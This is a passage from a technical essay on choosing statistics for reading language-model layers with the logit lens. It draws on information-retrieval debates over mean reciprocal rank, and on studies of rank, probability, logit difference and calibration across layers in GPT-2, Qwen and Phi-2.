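The argument that no information is added holds only for all positions together. At the last position alone, where researchers usually apply a lens, attention can bring in new information. An answer that becomes readable at layer 20 may already have been at that position in a form the lens couldn't read, or it may have just arrived from an earlier word. Log probability rises in both cases, so to tell them apart a researcher would have to apply more capable readers to the last position at earlier layers, or intervene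 on the attention that feeds it.

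## What search evaluation says about averaging ranks

Reciprocal rank is a proper score, but we still have to choose how to combine the ranks from many prompts into one figure for a layer. One layer can have the better mean reciprocal rank while another has the better mean rank. Researchers who evaluate search engines face the same choice, and they have argued in print since 2017 about which averages are legitimate.

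### Scoring a search engine by rank

To test a search engine, researchers collect queries, have people judge which documents are relevant to each one, and record where those documents appear in the engine's results. If a searcher needs only one good result, only the rank of the first relevant document matters. In 1999, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used this kind of rank to score question-answering systems at its Text REtrieval Conference. A system's score on each question was one divided by the rank of its first correct response, or zero if there was none, and its overall score was the mean over questions. NIST's *Reciprocal Rank*, a slide from that evaluation, lists "averages well" among the measure's properties.

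The closest parallel to a layer's readout is known-item search, in which each query has a single target document. NIST's *Known Item Search Evaluation*, from 2001, favors reciprocal rank for this task because it "emphasizes differences that matter". A drop from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the score by 0.5, while a drop from 101 to 102 lowers it by less than 0.0001. NIST also reported how often the target came first and how often the engine failed to list it.

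A researcher can score a layer in the same way by treating the prompt as the query, the answer token as the target document, and the whole vocabulary, sorted by score, as the list of results. The answer is always in this list, but it can be 50,000th. The preferences of a search engine's users can decide which differences in rank matter, but nobody uses a layer's readout in the ordinary running of a language model, so the researcher has to decide what the score is for.

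### Fuhr's objection and Sakai's reply

The dispute began with *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided* (Fuhr, 2017), which lists ten "Thou shalt not" rules for information retrieval (IR), the field that studies search. The first is not to compute mean reciprocal rank. Suppose system A finds the first relevant document at ranks 1, 2 and 4 on three queries, and system B finds it at rank 2 every time. System B has the better mean rank, 2 against 2.33, but system A has the better mean reciprocal rank, .58 against .50.

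Fuhr traced the problem to the type of scale. Reciprocal rank falls by .5 between ranks 1 and 2, and by the same amount between rank 2 and infinity. Fuhr concluded that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale, on which numbers show order but not distance. A mean requires an interval scale, on which equal numerical steps represent equal differences in what is measured. The median requires only order, but Fuhr noted that it would leave most systems tied, and recommended the mean rank instead. If a user's effort is proportional to the number of documents they read, a mean rank of 3 represents three times the effort needed with a perfect system.

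The example shows that the two averages can disagree. It counts against reciprocal rank only if the researcher wants to measure reading effort, because the mean rank gives the right answer only in that case.

Tetsuya Sakai questioned this step in 2020. According to Moffat's *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022), Sakai asked why a user could not regard the drop from rank 1 to rank 2 as equal to the drop from rank 2 to nothing. Sakai also objected that Fuhr's reasoning would rule out many other measures that work well in practice, and presented data on how often measures agreed with people who had compared two pages of results side by side. Such data can show that a measure puts pages in the right order, but not that its steps are the right size, because squaring every score would not change which page scored higher.

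### The proposal to make the steps equal

In 2021, Marco Ferrante, Nicola Ferro and Fuhr turned the objection into a general proposal. They used the representational theory of measurement, which treats measuring as assigning numbers to things in a way that preserves the relations between them. One of the theory's axioms for an interval scale, the solvability condition, says that if two points on the scale are some distance apart, any larger interval must contain a point at that distance from each of its ends.

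In *MS MARCO*, Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) illustrate the condition with lists of three documents, for which reciprocal rank can be 1, .50, .33 or 0. Since .50 and .33 differ by .17, the condition requires some list to score .83, which is .17 below the top score, but no list does. When the number of possible scores is finite, the condition holds only if they are equally spaced.

The proposed remedy, *intervalization*, sorts every possible list of results by the original measure and uses each list's place in that order as its new score. With only one target, such as an answer token, the lists differ only in the target's rank, so the new score falls by one step per rank. A layer study that intervalized its reciprocal ranks would therefore report the mean rank, as Fuhr had recommended.

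### Moffat's defense and the response to it

Moffat defends reciprocal rank by imagining a search company whose market research shows that users would pay one cent for a page of results if the first relevant document is at rank 1, half a cent if it is at rank 2, a third of a cent at rank 3, and a quarter of a cent at rank 4. In a sample of ten queries, the document is at rank 1 five times, rank 2 once, rank 3 three times and rank 4 once. The company could expect to earn 6.75 cents in total, or .675 cents per query, which is the mean reciprocal rank. This is an ordinary average of money, even though no single page could sell for .675 cents.

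On this view, a measure is legitimate if its values reflect how useful the results are to some group of users. Moffat applies this test to the mean rank and doubts that any user would mind a drop from rank 99 to rank 100 as much as a drop from rank 1 to rank 2.

The argument is weak because Moffat invented the prices. It shows that averaging reciprocal ranks is valid for users who value results that way, but includes no evidence that such users exist. The same reasoning could justify almost any measure for which someone can invent a rationale. When referees' verdicts are converted into numbers, a similar case, Moffat guards against this by requiring conference chairs to fix the conversion before they look at the outcomes. Layer studies could adopt the same rule, since a researcher who chooses the average after seeing the curves can often choose the layer too.

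Craswell and colleagues had already taken a position between the two sides. They agree that a measure needs equal steps, but want the steps to be equal in relevance as users perceive it. No list then has to score .83, as long as some level of perceived relevance corresponds to that number. They see no reason to think existing measures meet this standard, and call for studies of real users to build measures that do.

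Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) reply in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that equal spacing is part of what "interval scale" means, and that numbers don't gain that property by being chosen for a good reason. They also shift the argument to *meaningfulness*. A statement is meaningful in this technical sense if it stays true, or stays false, under every change of scale that the type of measurement allows.

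Their example compares five temperatures from Paris with five from Rome. The mean is lower in Paris in both Celsius (10.4 against 11.2) and Fahrenheit (50.72 against 52.16), so the comparison is meaningful. The geometric mean is higher in Paris in Celsius (5.40 against 5.27) but lower in Fahrenheit (46.74 against 48.17), so that comparison depends on the arbitrary choice of unit. On an ordinal scale, any change that preserves order is allowed. Turning ranks into reciprocal ranks keeps the order from best to worst, so if the ranks are only ordinal, a comparison of means that reverses under that change isn't meaningful. A comparison of medians over an odd number of prompts gives the same result with ranks or reciprocal ranks.

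The response identifies a real danger, but concedes that intervalization doesn't aim to make a measure reflect usefulness more accurately. Intervalization preserves the order of the original scores and discards the distances between them, including any that were correct.

The two sides also disagree about rank-biased precision, a measure that the critics accept. With its parameter at one half, it adds 1/2 for a relevant document at rank 1, 1/4 at rank 2, 1/8 at rank 3, and so on. If any combination of documents may be relevant, the possible totals are evenly spaced. Moffat points out that with only one relevant document, the scores for rank 1, rank 2 and a miss are .50, .25 and 0, in the same proportions as the reciprocal ranks that Fuhr rejected. Ferrante and colleagues answer that a scale should hold for all queries, including those with many relevant documents. A prompt with a single answer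 token is always like Moffat's case of one relevant document, so layer studies cannot avoid the dispute by using rank-biased precision.

In November 2022, the chairs of the 2023 European Conference on Information Retrieval sent senior reviewers guidelines that included the objection to averaging reciprocal rank, and asked them to check papers against it. Moffat (2023) complained about this in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* and gave an example. Eight professors at a university earn \$700, \$700, \$750, \$750, \$750, \$850, \$1,000 and \$1,000 a week, and the university has no other salary levels. Most people would give the average salary as \$812.50. Ferro confirmed by email that in his view no average is appropriate here, because the numbers don't come from an interval scale. On Moffat's reading of this position, averaging would become legitimate if the university also offered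 salaries of \$800, \$900 and \$950, even if nobody earned them.

The salary example is a strong objection to requiring that the available values be equally spaced. Dollars have equal steps whatever salaries a university offers, and the average describes the payroll, not a typical professor's grade. Reciprocal rank has no such independent unit until somebody supplies one, so the example doesn't justify every use of reciprocal rank.

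Giner (2023), in *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures*, explains that neither side persuades the other because Ferrante and colleagues assume the representational theory of measurement and Moffat's argument doesn't rely on it. Within that theory, Giner classes reciprocal rank as ordinal. But the framework defines the size of an interval between two lists as the number of lists in it, which already assumes that the steps between consecutive lists are equal.

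Craswell and colleagues tested how much the choice between mean and median matters. They split the queries of a large search benchmark into two random halves, compared pairs of systems in each half, and repeated this 100 times. With the mean reciprocal rank, the results from the two halves agreed for 91 to 93 percent of pairs in the document-ranking task, depending on the significance test. With the median, they agreed for only 80 to 81 percent. Most of the gap came from partial agreement, for instance when the same system scored better in both halves but the difference was significant in only one. The results conflicted outright no more often with the median (about 3 to 4 percent) than with the mean (about 4 to 6 percent). The experiment supports the mean as the more sensitive and repeatable statistic. It can't show that users would prefer the systems that score better on the mean, because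 a measure can be wrong in the same way on both halves.

### Choosing an average for a layer

Suppose that on three prompts the answer has ranks 1, 1 and 1,000 at layer 10, and rank 5 every time at layer 20.

| Statistic | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median rank | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Hit@1 | .667 | 0 | 10 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | .667 | .200 | 10 |
| Mean rank | 334 | 5 | 20 |
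| Geometric mean rank | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Hit@10 | .667 | 1 | 20 |

All six statistics depend on one curve. Let $H(k)$ be hit@k, the fraction of prompts on which the answer is among the top $k$ tokens. Then

$$\text{mean reciprocal rank}=\sum_{k\ge1}\frac{H(k)}{k(k+1)}$$

$$\text{mean rank}=1+\sum_{k\ge1}\bigl(1-H(k)\bigr)$$

$$\text{mean log rank}=\sum_{k\ge1}\bigl(1-H(k)\bigr)\ln\!\left(1+\tfrac1k\right)$$

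and the geometric mean is the exponential of the mean log rank. The formulas differ in how much weight they give each cut-off. Mean reciprocal rank gives a weight of one half to the top place, one sixth to the top two and one twelfth to the top three. The mean rank weights all cut-offs equally, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 almost all its weight falls on cut-offs that few researchers would ever use. A climb from rank 10 to rank 1 covers 90 percent of the range of reciprocal rank, 21 percent of the range of log rank, and .02 percent of the range of rank itself.

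A layer whose hit rate is at least as high as another's at every cut-off does at least as well on all of these averages. That comparison also passes Ferrante and colleagues' test, since it uses only order. The dispute matters only when the hit-rate curves cross. Here layer 10 leads for every $k$ up to 4, and layer 20 leads from 5 to 999. Plotting the curves shows this crossing, which a single average hides.

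When the curves cross, the choice of layer depends on how the readout will be used. If a system stops at a layer and outputs its top token, hit@1 is the right measure, because a near miss is still a wrong answer. Layer 10 would be right on two of the three prompts and layer 20 on none. If the system instead passes ten candidates to a slower checker, hit@10 is the right measure and layer 20 is the better place to stop.

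The mean rank suits someone who tests the candidates in order, each test taking the same effort, until one proves correct. This is Fuhr's notion of effort, and at layer 10 the search would take 334 tests on average. Reciprocal rank would suit someone who reads the list from the top and values each position as Moffat's customers do.

The geometric mean gives an improvement from rank 10,000 to 1,000 the same weight as one from 10 to 1. Fuhr recommends this kind of mean where differences are roughly proportional to the values, so it is useful for tracking an answer that starts far down the ranking. The median describes a typical prompt. At layer 10, it would be 1 whether the third rank were 2 or 50,000.

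A researcher who only wants to know whether the answer is "present" in a layer has no such use in mind, and so lacks the external reason that Moffat requires for choosing one weighting over another. The ranks may also contain errors from the lens. If the rank of 1,000 is a lens error on one prompt, it largely determines the mean rank, but it lowers the mean reciprocal rank by at most a third of a point and doesn't change the median.

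### Ranks within a smaller set of candidates

Researchers often rank an answer against a short list of alternatives instead of the whole vocabulary. Walid Krichene and Steffen Rendle warned in 2020 that this shortcut, then common in tests of recommender systems, can reverse the comparison between two systems. Suppose the answer has rank $r$ among $N$ tokens, and a researcher ranks it against $m$ wrong tokens drawn at random. Its expected rank in the sample is

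$$1+m\,\frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the answer is ranked against 99 random alternatives. An answer that ranks 500th in the full vocabulary has an expected rank of about 2 in the sample, and comes first in about 37 percent of draws. An answer that ranks 5th comes first in more than 99 percent of draws, because the sample rarely includes any of the four tokens above it.

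Sampling reverses the order of the two layers above. In the full vocabulary, layer 10 has the higher mean reciprocal rank, .667 compared with .200 for layer 20. When the answer is ranked against 99 random alternatives, the expected value is .81 for layer 10 and above .99 for layer 20. Hit@1 also reverses, from .67 for layer 10 and 0 for layer 20 to .71 and .99. Ranks 1 and 5 are almost indistinguishable in the sample, so the difference that remains comes mainly from the one prompt where layer 10 places the answer far down the list.

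Restricting the candidates to tokens of the answer's type can improve the answer's rank. In the five-token example, *Paris* ranks fourth at layer 1, behind *the*, *a* and *of*, but first if *London* is the only rival. The restricted rank shows that the readout scores the right city above the wrong one, and the full rank shows that the model would not name a city if it stopped at that layer. Removing other candidates can never worsen the answer's rank, so with the same cut-off, the first-crossing layer for a restricted set is never later than the one for the full vocabulary, and it may be much earlier.

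### Chance levels

A smaller candidate set also makes the correct answer more likely to rank high by chance. If the answer is equally likely to hold any rank among $N$ candidates, hit@k is $k/N$ on average, the mean rank is $(N+1)/2$, and the mean reciprocal rank is $\frac1N\sum_{r=1}^{N}\frac1r$.

| Statistic at chance | Four options | 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | .25 | .00002 |
| Mean rank | 2.5 | 25,000.5 |
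| Geometric mean rank | 2.2 | about 18,400 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | .52 | .00023 |

A mean reciprocal rank of .50 is slightly below chance among four options but more than 2,000 times the chance level in the full vocabulary.

Searching for the earliest success across layers raises the chance level further. If ten layers each ordered four options at random and independently, the right option would come first in at least one layer on 94 percent of prompts. If they ordered 50,000 tokens the same way, the right token would reach the top ten in at least one layer on only 0.2 percent of prompts. Neighboring layers resemble each other, so the true figures are lower, but a first-crossing layer for four options still needs to be compared with what guessing would give. These figures also assume that all options or tokens are equally likely to rank high, but a readout with no information about the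 prompt may still put common words near the top.

### Ties

The usual formula for rank gives a tied answer the best available place. This can matter a lot in link prediction, in which a model fills in a missing entry in a database of facts. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found in 2020 that some neural models gave many wrong entries exactly the same score as the correct one. Those models had looked much better than they were because evaluation code ranked the correct entry first in a tie.

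Rounding can create ties in a language model's output. The common 16-bit number format bfloat16 has only 128 distinct values from 16 up to 32. If thousands of tokens have logits in that range and the software stores them in this format, many must share a value.

An old search measure handles ties fairly. Expected search length, for which Giner gives the general formula, is the number of irrelevant items a user passes over before finding enough relevant ones, when the order within a tied group is random. With one answer, $j$ tokens above it and $i$ tokens level with it, the expected search length is $j+i/2$, and the expected rank is one more:

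$$\mathbb E[r]=1+j+\frac i2$$

At layer 3 of the five-token example, *Paris* has one token above it and three tied with it, so its expected rank is 3.5 instead of 2. This correction works for the mean rank, but the reciprocal of the expected rank is too low a score. If four options tie, the expected rank is 2.5 and its reciprocal is .40, whereas the average of $1/r$ over the four places is .52, the chance level.

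## Rank and probability measured on the same runs

A layer's readout gives the answer both a rank and a probability, and researchers often plot the two against depth side by side. The answer usually ranks near the top many layers before its probability becomes high. Softmax can produce this gap even when the answer's logit rises by the same amount at every layer, so the gap does not by itself establish that the computation has two stages. Some researchers have interpreted it that way, with one stage that finds an answer and a later one that increases confidence in it.

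### How a steady rise can look like a jump

Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and every token except the answer has the same logit. If the answer's logit is higher by $d$, its probability is

$$p=\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d}+49{,}999}$$

A lead of one logit puts the answer at rank 1 with a probability of about .00005. Leads of 8, 10, 12 and 14 logits give probabilities of about .06, .31, .77 and .96. If the lead grows by half a logit per layer, the answer ranks first from layer 1 onward, but its probability is only about .06 at layer 16 and then climbs to about .77 by layer 24. On a graph, this rise looks like a sudden decision, although every layer adds the same amount to the lead.

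Taking log odds removes the bend in the curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=d-\ln 49{,}999\approx d-10.8$$

The probability passes one half at a lead of 10.8 logits, where one more logit adds about 25 percentage points. At a lead of one logit, another logit adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Rank creates the opposite distortion, because most tokens have logits near the average. Suppose the other tokens' logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and the answer's logit starts at their average and rises in steps of 2.

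| Answer's logit above the average | Rank (approx.) | Probability (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | .000003 |
| 2 | 7,900 | .00002 |
| 4 | 1,100 | .0001 |
| 6 | 68 | .001 |
| 8 | 3 | .008 |
| 10 | 1 | .06 |
| 12 | 1 | .31 |
| 14 | 1 | .77 |
| 16 | 1 | .96 |

Rank improves almost entirely in the first three steps, and probability almost entirely in the last three. A graph of both would seem to show two phases, with the answer first rising in rank and then gaining probability.

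### Idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues reported this two-phase pattern in real models in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022). They wanted text that a model could complete only from memory, so they collected 814 English idioms, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill". They left out short idioms and those whose last word a model could guess from part of the phrase. They counted the idioms a model completed correctly as memorized, which gave 364 for GPT-2 medium and 392 for GPT-2 large. For comparison, they used the idioms each model got wrong and passages of similar length from Wikipedia. They also tested two sizes of BERT, a model that fills in missing words.

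Haviv and colleagues decoded each layer with $\mathrm{softmax}(E h_\ell)$, where $E$ is the output matrix, and followed the token that the model finally chose, whether or not it was correct. In GPT-2 large, which has 36 layers, the mean rank of this token on memorized idioms improved from about 3,000 to near the top by layer 20, while its mean probability stayed below .1. In a second phase, the probability rose to more than .6. On the other two sets of prompts, the probability ended at about .2 and the two phases were less distinct. They named the phases "candidate promotion" and "confidence boosting", and took them as a sign that the model retrieves memorized text in its early layers.

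A rough calculation shows that little of this requires two phases. Under the normal distribution in the table, a token at rank 3,000 has log odds of about −9.7. A probability of .1 corresponds to −2.2, and .6 to +0.4. The answer would gain about 7.5 logits over the first 20 layers and only 2.6 over the last 16, so confidence boosting would be the slower phase. If the probability at layer 20 were .01 instead of .1, the answer would gain about 5 logits over each stretch of layers. The calculation treats averages over hundreds of idioms as if they described one prompt, and it assumes a spread of 2. Even so, it shows that the late surge in probability isn't evidence that the later layers work differently.

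The averages also don't show how much the idioms differ from one another. A mean probability just below .1 could arise because every idiom is near .1, or because one in ten is near 1 and the rest are near zero. When Haviv and colleagues grouped the memorized idioms in GPT-2 medium by their curves, 55 percent fell into a group whose answers ranked well from the start. The mean starting rank of about 6,000 therefore came mostly from the other 45 percent. Their decoding formula leaves out the final normalization. If the code did the same, a growing residual stream could raise the probability without changing the order of the tokens.

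Haviv and colleagues also intervened in GPT-2 medium on 100 memorized idioms. Each layer's feed-forward network, the part that works on each position separately, adds up 4,096 weighted vectors. They set either the ten largest contributions or all the others to zero, in up to three neighboring layers at a time. Removing the smaller contributions from the first layer changed the predicted token every time. The effect dropped steeply over the first ten layers. Interventions in the upper layers rarely changed the prediction, but they lowered its probability by as much as 33 percent.

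This experiment shows that recall depends on the early layers. It doesn't show that those layers have already retrieved the answer, because every later layer works from their output and is affected by damage to them. It also doesn't show that the upper layers do a different job. In the equal-score example, an answer whose lead falls from 14 logits to 10 still ranks first, but its probability falls from .96 to .31. Upper layers that added real evidence for the answer would produce the same result.

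Haviv and colleagues also compared the two statistics by training classifiers to tell memorized idioms from the rest, using each model's curves of rank or probability across layers. For GPT-2 medium, the probabilities at all layers gave an accuracy of 84.6 percent, the ranks gave 63.2 percent, and the final probability alone gave 79.5 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The ranks were at a disadvantage because the token being followed is the model's own output, so it ranks first at the final layer whether it is right or wrong.

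*LayerLens* found more information in ranks by measuring how early a token enters the top of the list, how steadily it rises and whether it stays at the top. When one correct and one incorrect prediction were picked at random, a score built from these features was higher for the correct one about 82 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the final probability. Tokens whose rank improved only in the last quarter of the layers were wrong 86 percent of the time.

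### The Eiffel Tower and the logit difference

A third statistic, the *logit difference*, is the answer's logit minus that of a chosen competitor, such as the logit of *Paris* minus the logit of *Rome*. It avoids both the flat start of the probability curve and the steps of rank. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend calculating several statistics, but trust the logit difference most when the statistics give conflicting results.

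In their main example, they plot several statistics from the same patching runs on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank jumps around layer 15, as the answer moves into second and then first place, and shows none of the other changes. Around layer 17, a modest increase in the logit difference produces a jump in probability. The log probability levels off after layer 17 and the probability after layer 18, because the answer is already nearly certain. Someone looking for the layer that matters most would pick layer 15 from the rank and layer 17 from the probability.

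Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because layers add vectors to the residual stream, and apart from the final normalization, each addition changes the difference between two logits by a fixed amount. The effect on probability depends on how high the answer's logit already is relative to the others. They note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. In the equal-score example, the step from 4 to 6 logits adds less than 1 point, and the step from 10 to 12 adds 46. Taking a difference also cancels any contribution that raises both candidates equally, such as one from a part of the network that detects only that the next word is a city.

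The logit difference can improve just because the competitor's logit falls. Suppose the patched run starts with *Rome* 14 logits above the ordinary tokens and *Paris* 6 above them, a difference of −8. If a patch damages the model and halves both leads, the difference improves to −4, which looks like getting halfway to a tie. But the probability of *Paris* barely rises, from .0003 to .0004, while that of *Rome* falls from .96 to .02. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this case and advise checking the two logits separately.

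The logit difference has two further problems when used with a lens. A positive difference, like a good rank within a short list of candidates, doesn't mean that the answer ranks first in the whole readout. The difference also changes with the scale of the logits, so a layer that only makes the model less sure reduces it, even though every token keeps its rank.

Some questions have no single correct token or competitor. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the", which calls for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", which doesn't. After comparing several statistics, they chose the average logit of over 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things. A model passed on a pair of sentences if the difference was positive for the first and negative for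 the second. The four models passed on 45 to 50 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Averaging prevents one well-suited noun from deciding the result, but it gives equal weight to hundreds of nouns the model would never produce in that sentence. The average can therefore favor people even when the most likely next word is a thing.

### Countries, capitals and reciprocal rank

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used reciprocal rank to follow two tokens at once. They gave models one solved example and then a question such as "What is the capital of Poland?". In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, *Poland* ranked first from layer 15 to layer 18 and *Warsaw* from layer 19 onward. The reciprocal ranks of the two tokens form an X when plotted against depth. The pattern also appeared when models had to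 capitalize words or put verbs into the past tense, and in models of up to 176 billion parameters. Merullo and colleagues concluded that the model first retrieves the country and then, about two-thirds of the way through the network, abruptly converts it into the capital.

Reciprocal rank exaggerates how abrupt the switch is. When two tokens trade first and second place, one token's reciprocal rank falls from 1 to .5 and the other's rises from .5 to 1, even if their logits changed by only a tenth. The averages also include only questions the model answered correctly, so every answer curve has to end at 1.

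An intervention provides stronger evidence for the conversion. Merullo and colleagues took the vector that the feed-forward network added at layer 19 on the Poland question and used it to replace the feed-forward outputs at layers 18 to 23 in an unrelated text. That text repeated the meaningless list "table mug free China", so that *China* was the expected next word. The replacement promoted *Beijing*, although nothing in the text indicated that a capital should come next. The vector therefore carries something like an instruction to name the capital. But replacing several layers' outputs seemed to be necessary, and they thought it likely that the model normally adds such vectors over several layers, which would make the conversion more gradual than the X suggests.

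They convert the mean reciprocal rank back into a rank and describe the average result as a rise from roughly 10th to 3rd place. A mean reciprocal rank of one third does not mean that the correct capital typically came third, because the 21 percent of cases in which it came first contribute .21 to the mean. In the remaining cases the reciprocal rank averages about .15, equivalent to sixth or seventh place.

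When the prompt included the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", *Warsaw* ranked first from layer 16 instead of layer 19, and the X disappeared. Removing feed-forward networks also did much less harm when the model could copy the answer from the prompt. The difference in ranks is hard to explain as an artifact, because the token ranks and the removal experiment both suggest that the model reaches the answer by a different route when it can copy it.

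### Near-zero probability taken as "no decision"

*Semantic Gravity Wells* studies why a model often uses a word it has been told not to use. It tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts that call for one obvious word, with and without an instruction forbidding that word. On prompts where the model gave the word a probability of at least .8 without the instruction, it used the word in 44 percent of its replies with the instruction.

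The study used the logit lens to find where successes and failures diverge. At layers 0 to 21, the word's probability was near zero in every condition, and the study concludes that the model "has not yet 'decided' on any particular token". From layer 22, the probabilities in successes and failures diverge. For prompts with a strong pull toward the word, its final probability was .86 in failures and .22 in successes, compared with .94 and .93 without the instruction.

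The flat stretch doesn't support that conclusion. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so if the other tokens had equal scores, the forbidden word could lead them by 5 logits and still have a probability of only .001. On a graph that runs from 0 to 1, this looks the same as no lead. The word's rank or log odds would show whether it was already ahead, but the study reports neither by layer.

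It does report how much each part of the network adds to the word's own logit, which is different from the word's lead over other tokens. At the last layer, on the prompts with a strong pull, the feed-forward network added 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The last layer therefore added a net 8.5 to the forbidden word's logit in successes, yet the word's probability had been falling since about layer 25. Either other tokens gained more, or the final normalization shrank the word's lead. A large contribution to a token's logit therefore doesn't show that the token has become more likely.

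In a patching experiment, the study copied the state at the answer position from the run without the instruction into the run with it. Up to layer 17, this changed the word's probability by less than .01. At layer 27, it raised the probability by .38 in successes. This is good evidence that the instruction takes effect at that position only in the late layers. It doesn't show whether the word was present earlier, because both prompts ask the same question and, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress, patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. If *Paris* were present at layer 10 in both runs, swapping the states would change nothing.

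In *HyperLens*, Lu, Fan and Xu (2026) found a difference that flat curves had concealed. They measured the average confidence of Qwen2.5-7B at each layer while it wrote code for easy and hard problems. With the logit lens, the curves for easy and hard problems were indistinguishable. When they passed each layer's state through the model's last five layers before decoding it, the curves separated clearly, with confidence rising sooner on the easy problems.

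The shape of softmax could explain part of this. Leads of 2 and 4 logits give probabilities of .0001 and .001, which look identical on a graph. If the last layers add 8 logits to both, the probabilities become .31 and .77. But the last layers also do their own computation, so the new curves reflect that as well as what the earlier state contained. The curves also measure the model's confidence in its own predictions, and those predictions may be wrong.

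### Late layers that change confidence

A change in probability near the end of the network may have little to do with which answer the model prefers. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons lower the model's confidence through the final normalization.

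To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons in GPT-2 Small at their average activity, first letting the normalization respond and then holding its scale constant. Holding the scale constant made no significant difference to the effect of fixing 100 randomly chosen neurons. It removed much of the effect of fixing six entropy neurons, as expected if they work through the normalization.

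In another test, the input was a 100-token passage shown twice, so the model could predict each token in the second pass by copying from the first. Holding one entropy neuron at its average level from the first pass cut the entropy of the output by up to 70 percent, so the neuron normally makes the model much less certain. This raises the loss slightly when the prediction is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. A similar reduction in confidence would greatly affect whether an answer passes a probability cut-off. If the last layer shrinks a lead of 12 logits by a fifth, the probability in the equal-score example falls from .77 to .23 while the answer stays first.

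Some such adjustments can also change ranks. Stolfo and colleagues also found "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Because this shifts common and rare tokens by different amounts, it can reverse the order of a common and a rare token whose logits are close.

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured how confidence and accuracy change over several layers. They applied the logit lens to Phi-2, a 32-layer model, as it answered multiple-choice questions. To measure miscalibration, they grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If a layer's average confidence on a group of questions is 80 percent and its accuracy is 55 percent, the gap for that group is 25 points.

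Phi-2's accuracy began to rise at layer 22 and was nearly flat from layer 26, by which point its answers had mostly settled. Miscalibration grew until about layer 28, as the model became overconfident, and then fell through the last layer. Three other models showed similar trends. On reasoning tasks, accuracy kept rising gradually, so Joshi and colleagues could not separate the fall in miscalibration from improvements in the answers.

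They also averaged the direction in which the residual stream moved over Phi-2's last three layers, and added a small amount of it back as the model ran. This improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on questions from other datasets, which confirms that Phi-2's confidence can change while its accuracy stays the same. The direction did not work in Mistral or Llama 2, so it isn't a general way to control confidence.

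On 786 factual statements that GPT-2 medium completed correctly, Haviv and colleagues found that the mean probability of the answer fell from .62 to .21 in the last two layers. They attributed the drop to statements having several correct continuations, after finding more than one among the top five tokens for 82 of 100 statements. With a cut-off of one half on the mean probability, the model would appear to know the answer before the drop and to have lost it by the final output.

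### When probability hides an answer and when rank overstates it

Probability is most likely to hide early knowledge when the vocabulary is large and the answer is well ahead of most tokens, but by less than about 10 logits. A researcher can check for this by plotting the log odds for each prompt. If the log odds rise steadily while the probability stays flat, the later jump in probability comes from softmax and doesn't show when the model found the answer. If the log odds also jump, something changed at that layer. Steadily rising log odds don't prove that the model knows the answer, since they also rise for common words that would suit almost any prompt.

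When probabilities are calculated over only a few candidate answers, the size of the vocabulary can't explain a jump. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, applied the tuned lens to multiple-choice questions and calculated probabilities over the answer letters alone. If three of four letters have equal scores, the fourth needs a lead of only 1.1 logits to reach a probability of one half. In all five models, the probability of the letter the model finally chose still rose abruptly, so that letter's score must have risen well above the others within a few layers.

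But the rise came at similar layers whether the choice was right or wrong. Wrong choices reached a somewhat lower probability and tended to settle slightly later, though this association was mostly weak. A jump among answer letters shows when the model settles on a choice, whether or not it knows the answer.

Rank overstates knowledge when the answer's logit is only slightly higher than that of the second-ranked token. In the example with a spread of 2, the answer typically reaches first place at about 8.5 logits above the average, where its probability is only about .013. If the model stopped there, sampling from its distribution would produce another token about 99 times in 100. Always choosing the top token would produce the answer, but a change of a few tenths of a logit could put another token first. Reporting the gap between the top two logits along with the rank shows how secure first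 place is. A gap of 0.1 makes the answer only 11 percent more likely than the second-ranked token, while a gap of 3 makes it 20 times as likely.

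## Measures of distance from the final output

KL divergence and its symmetric relative, Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), compare a layer's whole readout with the final output, whereas rank, probability and the logit difference track one or two tokens that a researcher picks in advance. KL divergence and JSD therefore work on any text, including text with no single right continuation. But they also respond to tokens other than the answer and to the scale of the logits. KL divergence can stay high for many layers after the right answer first ranks top, and a low JSD doesn't guarantee that the right answer ranks top.

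### GPT-2 and its input

*interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens, plotted readouts from the largest GPT-2 (48 layers) on part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. One plot showed the top token at each layer. The early guesses were often wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", for example, an early guess was *million*, the final output was a comma, and the real text continued with *billion*. Another plot showed how the final output token ranked at each layer. It was usually near the top by the middle layers.

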